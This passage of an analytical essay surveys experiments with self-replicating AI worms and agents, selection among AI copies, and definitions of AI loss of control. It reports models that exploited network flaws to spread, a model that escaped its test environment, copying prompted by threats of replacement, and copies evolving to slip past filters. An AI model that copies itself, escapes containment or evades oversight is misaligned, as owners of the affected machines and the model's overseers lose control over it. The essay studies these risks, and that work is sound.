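Suppose ten machines on a network share one flaw and the others have different ones. Patching the shared flaw protects those ten machines and stops a fixed-code worm that depends on it, but the AI worm keeps spreading through the others. The Toronto runs are good evidence for this, because the worm used many different weaknesses in a single outbreak.

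These results are weaker evidence that the worm would find another way into a machine after someone had patched it. It identified 31.3 weaknesses on average across 33 machines, or about one per machine, so many of them may have had only one way in. Real computers often have several. Suppose a machine has three independent flaws and the worm has a 40 percent chance of exploiting each. The worm gets in with probability 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78. Patching one flaw lowers this to 0.64, but would stop a fixed-code worm that relied on that flaw. Patches still work against the AI worm, but defenders have to fix all three flaws to be sure of stopping it.

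They may also have to do it sooner, because three of the flaws the worm exploited by reading advisories had become public only in 2026. Many organisations still hadn't patched the flaw WannaCry exploited, though a patch had been available for months before WannaCry appeared. A worm that can use an advisory within days of publication would find far more of them unpatched.

Guan and colleagues also make an economic argument. Until now, attackers have had to choose between hiring experts to tailor an attack to one valuable target and releasing a worm that reaches many machines but can use only the attacks built into it. An AI worm tailors its attacks and runs on hijacked computers, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

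The model was surprisingly small. It fits on one GPU, and researchers had previously dismissed models of that size as too weak for this kind of work because they lose track of passwords they have found and write code that doesn't run. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough but lack knowledge. A model might identify the flaw in a web server but get the details of the attack wrong. Their harness supplies the missing facts when the model needs them. If they are right, a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do in a well-designed harness, and tests in simple harnesses will underestimate the danger.

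The researchers had planted the weaknesses, though they chose ones common in real corporate networks. The network had no defenders, and the researchers deliberately left out anything that would have made the worm harder to detect. On a real network, someone might have noticed a week of clumsy failed attacks, but a criminal would also have built a quieter worm. The experiment doesn't show which difference would matter more. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

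### Machines that can run the model

Both worms need machines with GPUs, which limits where they can run. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated whether cheap household devices would work instead. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and published the study on 12 October.

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No box had enough memory for a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across the boxes and connected them. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 500-token reply would take 21 minutes. If breaking into one more device took 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the model would need three days. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to double in number every few days.

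That is far slower than Slammer, but the growth is still exponential. If the number of copies doubles every three days, one copy becomes about a million in two months, as long as nobody removes any and suitable devices don't run out.

A self-replicating model has to install itself on hardware it hasn't seen before, as well as run there. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model working on 8 of the 9 types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The weights stayed the same from copy to copy, so the gain came from better notes.

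The test of spreading used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. An AI worm was placed on one and instructed to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

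Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that it was "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from others, including the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for such thresholds.

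Kurtzer is right about the hacking, because the worm could enter the imitation devices through an open port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call the result an upper bound on what would happen with real devices.

The devices in Zhou and Freeman's experiment were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and the models it installed must have been smaller. An agent that depends on a remote model can still count as a replicator, as BobClaw does. But Zhou and Freeman warn that a worm on household devices would have no central point to switch off, and in their test, turning off the server would have ended the outbreak. They do not claim otherwise. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

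His point about agency is weaker, because most definitions of agency allow the goal to come from someone else. Here, the researchers' software launched the worm, and the instruction to spread was in the prompt.

Saxton's own experiment illustrates how unreliable the smallest models still are. He put a model with a billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One anecdote about a model this small is weak evidence about a model twenty times larger, but a worm running on a model that makes up devices would presumably also make up passwords. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough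 estimate.

### How far stronger models change the results

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the best available, and the later ones are much better at attacking computers. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos, by itself, found and exploited real flaws that nobody had planted for it and escaped from its test environment, though it did not copy its weights. One can still criticize particular experiments for planting weaknesses, but that is no longer a reason to think that models need them.

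Open-weight models have followed closely. Opus 4.6, the model with the 81 percent success rate, appeared in February 2026. By October, Zhou and Freeman were testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose ability to attack computers the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged to be similar. Anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, so unlike Opus 4.6, it could copy itself. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

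So a lack of hacking skill is becoming less of an obstacle to self-replication, while model size is becoming more of one. Nolan reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up more than 5 terabytes, about forty times as much as the largest model that copied itself in the Palisade tests. Such a model can run only in a data centre, where its developer can watch it and switch it off. For now, the models best at hacking are the hardest to copy, while the smallest make the most mistakes. That gap in skill is narrowing as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B was already better at copying itself than Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters.

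Air, Guan, and Zhou and their colleagues all tested attackers on networks that nobody was defending. That objection would still apply if the models were stronger, and defenders can use language models too. Import AI expects people to release protective agents onto the internet that would work like white blood cells. It is still unclear whether better models help attackers or defenders more, and an experiment with both on the same network would be more informative than a higher success rate on an undefended one.

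### What happens without an instruction to spread

Every system in the 2026 experiments copied itself because researchers instructed it to in the prompt. Whether this weakens the results, as critics often say, depends on which danger one is worried about. Air and colleagues distinguish between people who deliberately release an AI worm and AI agents that replicate on their own initiative. A criminal would write much the same prompt as the researchers did, so the instruction is a realistic part of a test for the first danger.

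The other danger is that a model will copy itself without being told to, and these experiments can't test for that because the agents were instructed to replicate. The agents did sometimes make choices that nobody had suggested about how to carry out the instruction. Opus 4.6, for example, occasionally worked out that the weights it was supposed to copy were also on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded them from there instead. Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models tried to copy themselves without being told to, but those experiments gave the models a motive, such as a threat of replacement.

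A model's capability can rise without any change in its propensity, so better models will not settle this by themselves. A more capable model may even refuse more often, as GPT-5.4 did compared with GPT-5. A chain like the one from Canada to India could test this directly. In that chain, each copy passed on the original prompt, so every new copy started with an order to spread. Researchers could instead ask for exactly one copy, give that copy ordinary work, and see whether it ever makes another.

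## Selection: when copying does the work of a goal

Suppose researchers gave a thousand copies of a program ordinary work, and one of them made another copy because of a stray line in its notes. If the new copy inherited the line, it would tend to make copies too, and eventually most copies would be descendants of the one with the stray line. The population would look as if it were trying to spread, although neither the researchers nor any copy had that aim. Selection can produce this behaviour because variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common.

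### Three conditions and an example

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection. The members of a population must vary, offspring must tend to resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes or living things. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the Price equation, which describes how a trait's frequency changes over time, doesn't require them either. Selection can therefore act on programs as well as animals.

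Take two variants of a program, A and B, that differ only in that A makes 10 percent more copies of itself per generation. If A starts with a share p of the population, its share after n generations is

p × 1.1ⁿ / (p × 1.1ⁿ + 1 − p)

| A's starting share | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 150 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 99.2% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 54% | 99.99% |
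| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.012% | 62% |

If A and B start in equal numbers, A has almost completely replaced B after 50 generations. That would take five months at one generation every three days, which is roughly the pace Zhou and Freeman expect of a worm on household devices.

The formula doesn't account for luck, which matters most while a variant is rare. If B's copies replace themselves on average and the number of offspring varies at random, a single copy of A has only about an 18 percent chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants.

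Slammer's copies were identical, so no copy could inherit an advantage in spreading over the others. Every copy of Guan and colleagues' AI worm carries the same weights, but its notes can differ from those of other copies. In Anthropic's study, better notes made later copies more successful.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray designed Tierra to meet all three conditions. Its programs shared a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions. Each program had its own simulated processor, and only that program could write to its part of the block, though others could read and run the code there. To make random changes less destructive, Ray used a language of only 32 instructions and let programs find code by its pattern instead of its address. A jump instruction came with a short pattern of zeros and ones, and the processor went to the nearest stretch of code with the opposite pattern.

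This made parasites possible. The 80-instruction ancestor measures its own length by finding the patterns that mark its beginning and end, then calls a copying routine in its second half. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that length, which lacks the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But if a complete program is nearby, the offspring can find and use that program's copying routine, and it has much less to copy than the ancestor does.

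Hosts immune to parasites appeared later, and so did hyper-parasites, which exploit the parasites. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, while the largest had more than 23,000. Ray told the magazine that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce such variety.

Nothing in the parasite's 45 instructions represents a host, although it is natural to say that the parasite exploits one. It searches for a copying routine exactly as its ancestor did and happens to find another program's. The result of the search affects the parasite's behaviour only across generations, because such programs would have died out if the search had not produced copies.

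Ray also gave Tierra no criteria for which programs to favour. In most earlier simulations of evolution, the simulator selected programs by criteria its designer had chosen, then copied them. Ray thought such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because the programs were not free to "invent their own fitness functions".

### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled several kinds of simulated computer with random programs and set no criterion for success. Self-replicators tended to arise anyway, even without random mutation.

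One of these systems, BFF, holds many 64-byte strings. The computer picks two at random, joins them, runs the result as a single program and then separates them. A running program can rewrite its own text, so code in one half can overwrite the other half. A replicator is a string that reliably copies itself over any string it is joined to.

The 2024 paper credited these encounters with producing replicators. In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) separated the first appearance of a replicator from its later takeover. They counted a string as a replicator if most of its bytes survived five rounds of copying into random partners. The interacting strings produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Purely random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which half the bytes were working instructions took only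 450,000. Random generation therefore produces replicators faster than the encounters do, as long as instructions are common enough.

A replicator spreads by overwriting other programs, so it cannot spread if programs never interact. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build on pieces of code that earlier programs had copied together, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

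Neither stage needs a goal, since chance produces the first replicator and copying spreads it. Worms are still very unlikely to arise from random data on real computers. A minimal copying program in BFF's language takes four bytes and can target any other string, whereas the Slammer worm needed 376 bytes of working code and a particular flaw in someone else's software.

### Are computer viruses alive?

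In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford compared computer viruses with a list of properties of living things, including reproduction and storing a description of themselves. Viruses came close to having all of them, and he took this as a sign that the list was flawed. He argued that if a virus were alive, part of the computer around it would have to count as alive too.

By Ray's shorter definition, anything that replicates itself and can keep evolving without a fixed limit is alive. Computer viruses don't meet it because useful changes almost never arise in them by accident. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that some viruses alter their own code to stay ahead of antivirus software. But this leads to selection only if a copy inherits the change that got its parent past the scanner, and a virus that scrambles its code afresh each time doesn't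 pass that change on.

### The organism as agent, or selection as agent

Biologists often describe evolution in terms of agents. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), distinguishes two ways of doing this. One treats the evolved organism as the agent, as when a biologist asks what a cuckoo chick gains by pushing eggs out of the nest. The other treats selection as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses the best designs. Okasha thinks the first can be justified when an organism's traits work together towards one goal, but he is much more sceptical of the second.

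A Tierra parasite arguably meets Okasha's condition, since nearly everything it does helps it get copied. Selection in Tierra is a worse candidate for an agent because it has no foresight. A parasite that copies itself faster becomes more common even if it is about to run out of hosts.

This difference matters to defenders because an AI worm that reads about a coming patch can change its attack before the patch arrives. A worm population that adapts only through selection can do so only after the patch has removed some copies, and only if a variant that survives the patch already exists.

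### Agents that solve problems and also evolve

*Personality Self-Replicators*, published in March 2026 under the name eggsyntax, argues that agent-file replicators would adapt through both problem-solving and selection. BobClaw looks for a way around whatever blocks it. The agents that spread best become more common, along with whatever is in their files, including anything they have added themselves. Lineages can merge as well as split, because one agent can copy text from another. The essay predicts that such agents would become better at spreading and more inclined to do it.

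The essay presents the combination of easy copying and adaptation as new, because computer viruses copy themselves easily but can't adapt, and language models, which can, are hard to copy.

Each kind of adaptation can also speed up the other. One commenter expects agents to work out which changes would help them operate better and then deploy a copy with those changes. Selection would then act on designed improvements instead of random errors, most of which do harm. In the earlier example, a variant that starts as one in a million with a 10 percent advantage needs 145 generations to become the majority. If a redesign let it copy itself twice as often as its rivals, it would need 20.

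An agent of this kind can find free hosting, but it will eventually need money. People have set agents to earn it through prediction markets, gig work and new cryptocurrency tokens, mostly without success. The model provider can stop such an agent, but so can a hosting company by deleting its server or a payment company by closing its account. Stopping the agent is harder if it uses decentralised hosting, cryptocurrency and an open-weight model.

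The essay predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and wasted computing power, and describes a threat to civilisation as unlikely. Viruses can be expensive and persistent, though. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers used to run the Emotet malware and made arrests, but within a year Emotet was spreading again.

In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 percent, not counting scams that people start. The main reason was that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so the first replicators would depend on a few companies that could cut them off.

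One reader gave even odds that such replicators would appear by the end of the year, and expected them to produce many cheap offspring. An agent with one unit of cryptocurrency could give all of it to one copy or split it evenly among a hundred. In the second case, if a thief emptied one copy's wallet, the other 99 would carry on.

Another reader, who ran an OpenClaw agent, found it too passive to be dangerous because it kept asking for permission. They expected the risk to become serious in six to nine months, once open-weight models matched Opus 4.6. The forecast was about right for hacking, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Opus 4.6 by October. That weakens the main reason for the estimate of below 20 percent.

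A third reader had never seen a language model decide, unprompted, to buy itself a domain name. eggsyntax told another commenter that it mostly doesn't matter whether a lineage starts with a deliberate prompt, a careless one or a model's odd behaviour. That is true once a lineage gets going, because selection works the same way however the first copy arose. But the starting point affects how often lineages begin, and most new ones probably die out. eggsyntax also accepts that being able to mutate and spread doesn't guarantee success.

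### Personas that spread through people

Some AI personas, the characters that a chatbot takes on, spread through their users. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes personas, many of them preoccupied with spirals, whose users posted prompts online that helped other people create similar characters. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. These personas need people's help to spread, but they don't need to rent a server or break into anything.

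Observers disagree about whether such a persona is trying to spread. It may ask its user to post a message, but chain letters also include requests to pass them on, with threats of bad luck for anyone who doesn't. Letters with these threats became common because people copied them more often than letters without them. *Personality Self-Replicators* makes a similar comparison for OpenClaw agents, which can spread whether or not their personalities are genuine, just as a chain letter can spread whether or not it is true.

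The number of posts would grow whether a persona pursues its own spread or people merely copy it, so counting posts can't distinguish the two. A better test is to change which methods of spreading work and see whether the persona adapts. Suppose a forum starts deleting the prompts, and users tell their chatbots. A persona that pursues its own spread should suggest another forum or a disguised prompt. One that people merely copy would keep making the same request, and only the mix of personas would change, as those suited to other forums became more common.

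Both explanations could also be true of the same persona. A prompt may have spread because it makes a model act like a character who wants to spread, and the model may then play that character with some ingenuity.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the theory of selection to AI development as a whole. The argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* has two premises:

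1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their future to them.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, and some spread more widely than others. New systems also resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and this resemblance is enough even if no system literally reproduces. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that refuses to hand decisions to its AI may lose to one that does.

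In the second premise, "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads a thing's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. Hendrycks compares this to two AI agents, one with the rule "don't break the law" and the other with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better and companies will copy it.

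The definition is so broad that an AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish, even if it would let anyone switch it off. Selfishness in this sense is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist control.

### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think the argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". The first premise is plausible if the term includes people choosing which systems to keep, but the second only if it means blind selection, where nobody chooses. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and reproduce unequally, yet many breeds became docile because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

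On this account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and so far people control which AI systems get built and released. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs. But competition does not necessarily make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has still become safer because passengers and regulators demand safety.

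An AI might behave well only until its breeders release it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide its selfishness, so such deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, though Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't rule out selfishness that arises in some other way.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where people don't, but they have less faith in breeders. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Even if a developer selects for docility, platforms that use its systems may later select for virality or evasion of filters, and adversaries may select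 for skill at attacking.

Boudry replies that people who select for such traits are still breeders, even if their aims are bad, and that chess computers became far better than any human player without getting harder to control. The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while the language models in the replication experiments could break into computers, a skill that helps software escape.

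In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues to support their claim that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting or authorisation. The claim overstates the evidence, because Air and colleagues told their agents to make copies, and a notice about self-replication may have suggested the idea in Pan and colleagues' test. The experiments are better evidence that an escape is feasible than that any AI has begun one by itself.

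### What happens after an escape

The comparison with domestication doesn't cover software that has escaped human control, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does. They call an AI that copies itself without human supervision "feral" and agree with Hendrycks that competition among advanced feral AIs would be dangerous.

But escape alone doesn't start selection. Slammer spread outside anyone's control, and its code never changed. For this reason, the test that Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* is more useful than asking how capable a model is. They want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve. For BobClaw, regulators would check whether its copies inherit changes to their files and whether anyone has to approve each new copy.

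An escaped BobClaw would be only partly outside human control. Its files could change and spread without supervision, but a company would still train the model that reads them. A line telling copies to spread would have no effect if the model refused to follow it. Files whose wording didn't trigger a refusal would last longer, though, and files that moved to an open-weight model would escape the company's influence altogether.

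In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that today's language models have interests. He argues that genes have interests because their behavior affects how common they become, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. By that standard, a lineage of escaped agent files would have interests, because a line in the files that helped copies deceive a hosting company would become more common.

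Attempts to remove such software would add to the selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports a warning from Müller and colleagues that any imperfect control favours whatever can get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a provider's filter removes 99 percent of ordinary copies each month, and 100 copies out of a million happen to have wording it misses. If no copy reproduces in the meantime, about 10,000 ordinary copies and 100 resistant ones remain after one month, and about 100 of each remain after two, so the resistant share rises from one in ten thousand to half.

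A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* concluded that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will remove every copy. That goes too far, because the filter in the example also cut the population from a million to 200, few enough that defenders might find the rest by other means. The filter would do lasting damage only if defenders stopped there and let the resistant copies multiply.

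Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That record is good evidence that defenders can keep up with human programmers, who wrote nearly all the new versions of viruses, but weaker evidence that they can keep up with software that produces new versions of itself.

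## Loss of control: what the definitions require

Governments and researchers wrote most definitions of loss of control with advanced AI in mind, not worms. Nearly all require that people can no longer direct or stop a system. They differ over which systems they cover, whose control matters and how hard it must be to regain control. Whether a worm can meet a definition depends on these details.

### What the term means and how it might happen

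The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition doesn't mention agency or goals, but it covers only general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. That is close to the breadth Legg and Hutter require for intelligence. This limit is enough to exclude Slammer, however much damage it did.

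The report's explanation of how such a scenario could arise involves agency. An AI system would need capabilities that let it undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. These capabilities include acting autonomously on long-term plans, deceiving people, evading oversight, and making copies or variants of itself. The report defines them all by their observable effects, so a system could have them without being conscious.

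That list is part of a theory of how people might lose control of AI, not part of the term's definition. If a general-purpose system got beyond everyone's control without planning anything, the theory would be incomplete, but the definition would still apply.

The chapter covers only active loss of control, where a system works against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight stops working. Competition and trust lead them to delegate decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

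A fast worm fits neither description well. Slammer spread faster than people could respond, but it did nothing to evade oversight, and nobody had delegated a decision to it. The passive form has to include cases where people try to keep control but are too slow. Otherwise, neither form will cover the clearest example that worms provide.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both forms. It defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It mentions goals only when describing the active form, in which systems undermine control measures to pursue goals of their own. It also allows that people may cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

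In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control more broadly, as people having no reliable way to steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. The definition sets no minimum for how long the loss lasts or how hard it is to reverse. The panel was writing about an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. People stopped the agents, but even a brief loss of this kind can meet the panel's definition, while the international report's definition excludes any loss that people can easily reverse.

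"Autonomous" is the only word in the panel's definition that might require agency. Slammer counts as autonomous if the word means self-sufficient, but not if it means self-directed.

### The European and Californian texts

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code includes deception, power-seeking and self-replication among the possible sources of this risk, but doesn't require any of them. A model that nobody could shut down because it had too many copies would therefore meet the definition even if it didn't seek power or deceive anyone.

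California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. The law covers frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, including a loss of control of such a model that causes death or injury. The law also has a category of catastrophic risk for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. These include incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

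"Evade" suggests that the model acts to escape, whereas "loss of control" could also describe an accident. A court might one day have to decide whether that difference matters. It won't matter for most self-replicating software, because the models involved are too small for the law to cover. The model in Guan and colleagues' worm fits on one GPU and almost certainly took far less computing to train than the law's threshold.

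### Losing control without anything else gaining it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which no player can reliably win.

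Under this definition, whoever has or loses control must have goals, but the cause of the loss can be anything that stops them from getting what they want. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without AI gaining any, and that AI far below superintelligence (intelligence well beyond any human's) can already cause this.

They say a person needs four things to stay in control: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and subordinates or subsystems whose goals fit the person's own. Slammer broke the loop by doing most of its spreading before anyone could intervene. An AI worm could also exceed defenders' capacity by attacking through more weaknesses than they have staff to fix.

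The definition is too broad for a regulator who needs to know which incidents to report. Chin and colleagues apply it to courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle and to companies that overestimate what AI can do for them. It is better suited to finding out what went wrong, because it directs attention to whose plans failed and at which step.

It also helps answer an old objection, that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. This is true of Slammer itself, which had no means of receiving orders, so even its author could not steer it once it was running. But the owners of the infected machines lost control of their own networks, which they had controlled until that day.

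### Degrees of loss, and whether it is permanent

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, proposed in 2025 to grade cases by severity and persistence instead of looking for a single threshold. Severity is how many people a loss of control affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. They call a case with little of either a deviation. Bounded loss of control is severe but people can end it, and strict loss of control is both severe and persistent.

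Neither scale depends on the system's goals or intelligence, so the scheme is easy to apply to a worm. Slammer had low persistence, because restarting a machine removed the worm and patching kept it out. It counts as a deviation or as bounded loss of control, depending on how severe one considers a day of disrupted networks. PlugX fits the scheme less well, because it has done limited harm to society as a whole but persists on old USB drives. None of the three grades covers a loss of control that is mild but very hard to end, which is what much self-replicating software causes.

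*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plans on the international report's wording, which covers both losses that are "extremely costly" to reverse and losses that are impossible to reverse. Response teams and backup systems can shorten a reversible loss, but only prevention helps with an irreversible one. A permanent loss would not necessarily lead to extinction or even catastrophe, but the resulting situation would last indefinitely.

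Permanence is hard to judge with a worm because a few surviving copies can start a new outbreak. Defenders who have cleaned every computer they know of may have regained control for good, or only until somebody plugs in an old infected drive. They can only find out by waiting, and even a long quiet period is weak evidence that the worm is gone if a copy can sit unused for years.

### A definition from the developer's point of view

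Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the viewpoint of the company that developed a model. On their definition, loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. The definition comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguished four kinds of control:

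- explicit control: the system follows orders literally, which is impossible for an order such as "disobey me";
- implicit control: it uses common sense to interpret an order;
- intention-based control: it works out what people want and does that;
- delegated control: it acts on what it thinks people would approve of, without waiting for an order.

Uuk and colleagues count only failures of implicit or intention-based control as loss of control. Suppose Alice asks BobClaw to copy itself so that she has a backup. The common-sense reading of her request is to make one copy. If BobClaw made a thousand, it would have followed her literal order but escaped the implicit control she was relying on.

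Nothing so far requires a system to seek power, and they accept that a system could be out of control merely because it is unpredictable. But they assess only AI that resists oversight and gathers resources without anyone having intended it, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but ten thousand copies on machines in fifty countries would also be hard to remove, even if none of them resisted.

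They also call autonomy necessary for loss of control and include agency among eight properties that matter for it. They took these properties from earlier writings on how power-seeking AI might escape control, all of which treat agency as central. Agency is therefore on the list because of the scenario they chose, so its inclusion is not independent evidence that every loss of control involves an agent.

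### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues then examined 19 studies for evidence that AI systems have the eight properties. Some studies dealt with several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Three authors separately judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the findings would hold outside the experiment. They scored each point as reasonable, needing caution, or insufficient.

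A single score of "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. If most scores were "caution", the study made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether its findings supported the property. A rating of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" required at least two scores of "reasonable". Combining the studies gave a rating for each property. The last column of the table shows how the ratings would change with stricter or more lenient scoring.

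| Property | Assessments | Rating | Strict to lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that works well in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
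| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training measures success) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

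These ratings grade the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that a claim is true. "Weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports the claim but has serious limitations, and such a claim could still be very likely true. The scale is coarse. Nearly four in five of the individual scores were "caution", and all three raters agreed on 60 percent of the items.

The ratings are also out of date, though the paper appeared in October 2026. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and the ratings cover systems available up to the middle of that year. All the experiments in which AI agents broke into machines and copied models onto them came later.

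Autonomous replication got the low rating of "speculative" because Pan and colleagues found evidence for it and Black and colleagues found evidence against it. But only Black and colleagues tested whether models could obtain computers and keep copies running, so both sets of findings can be right. "Speculative" is therefore a misleading description of what researchers knew, even in 2025.

Uuk and colleagues published their rules so that others could add studies. If the experiments by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues each scored mostly "caution", three studies would support autonomous replication and one would oppose it. The rating would then probably rise to weakly plausible.

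The rating could never rise further, because under the rules a property cannot be rated highly plausible if any study provides even weak evidence against it. The failures of models from early 2025 would therefore hold down the rating of every later model. This rule suits a fixed property of one system, but not an ability that improves with each generation. The rating should be based only on studies of recent models.

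The evidence for agency is limited in a different way, because it comes from simulated workplaces and from tests of how long a task models can complete, mostly in software. Uuk and colleagues consider it good evidence of agency in narrow areas but doubt that it extends to others. This doubt would apply less to a worm than to most systems, because breaking into computers and installing programs on them is software work.

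None of the 19 studies scored "reasonable" for how well its findings would hold outside the experiment. Responsible studies of the most dangerous abilities may never score higher, because nobody should release an AI worm on the internet to measure how far it spreads.

### One copy and the whole population

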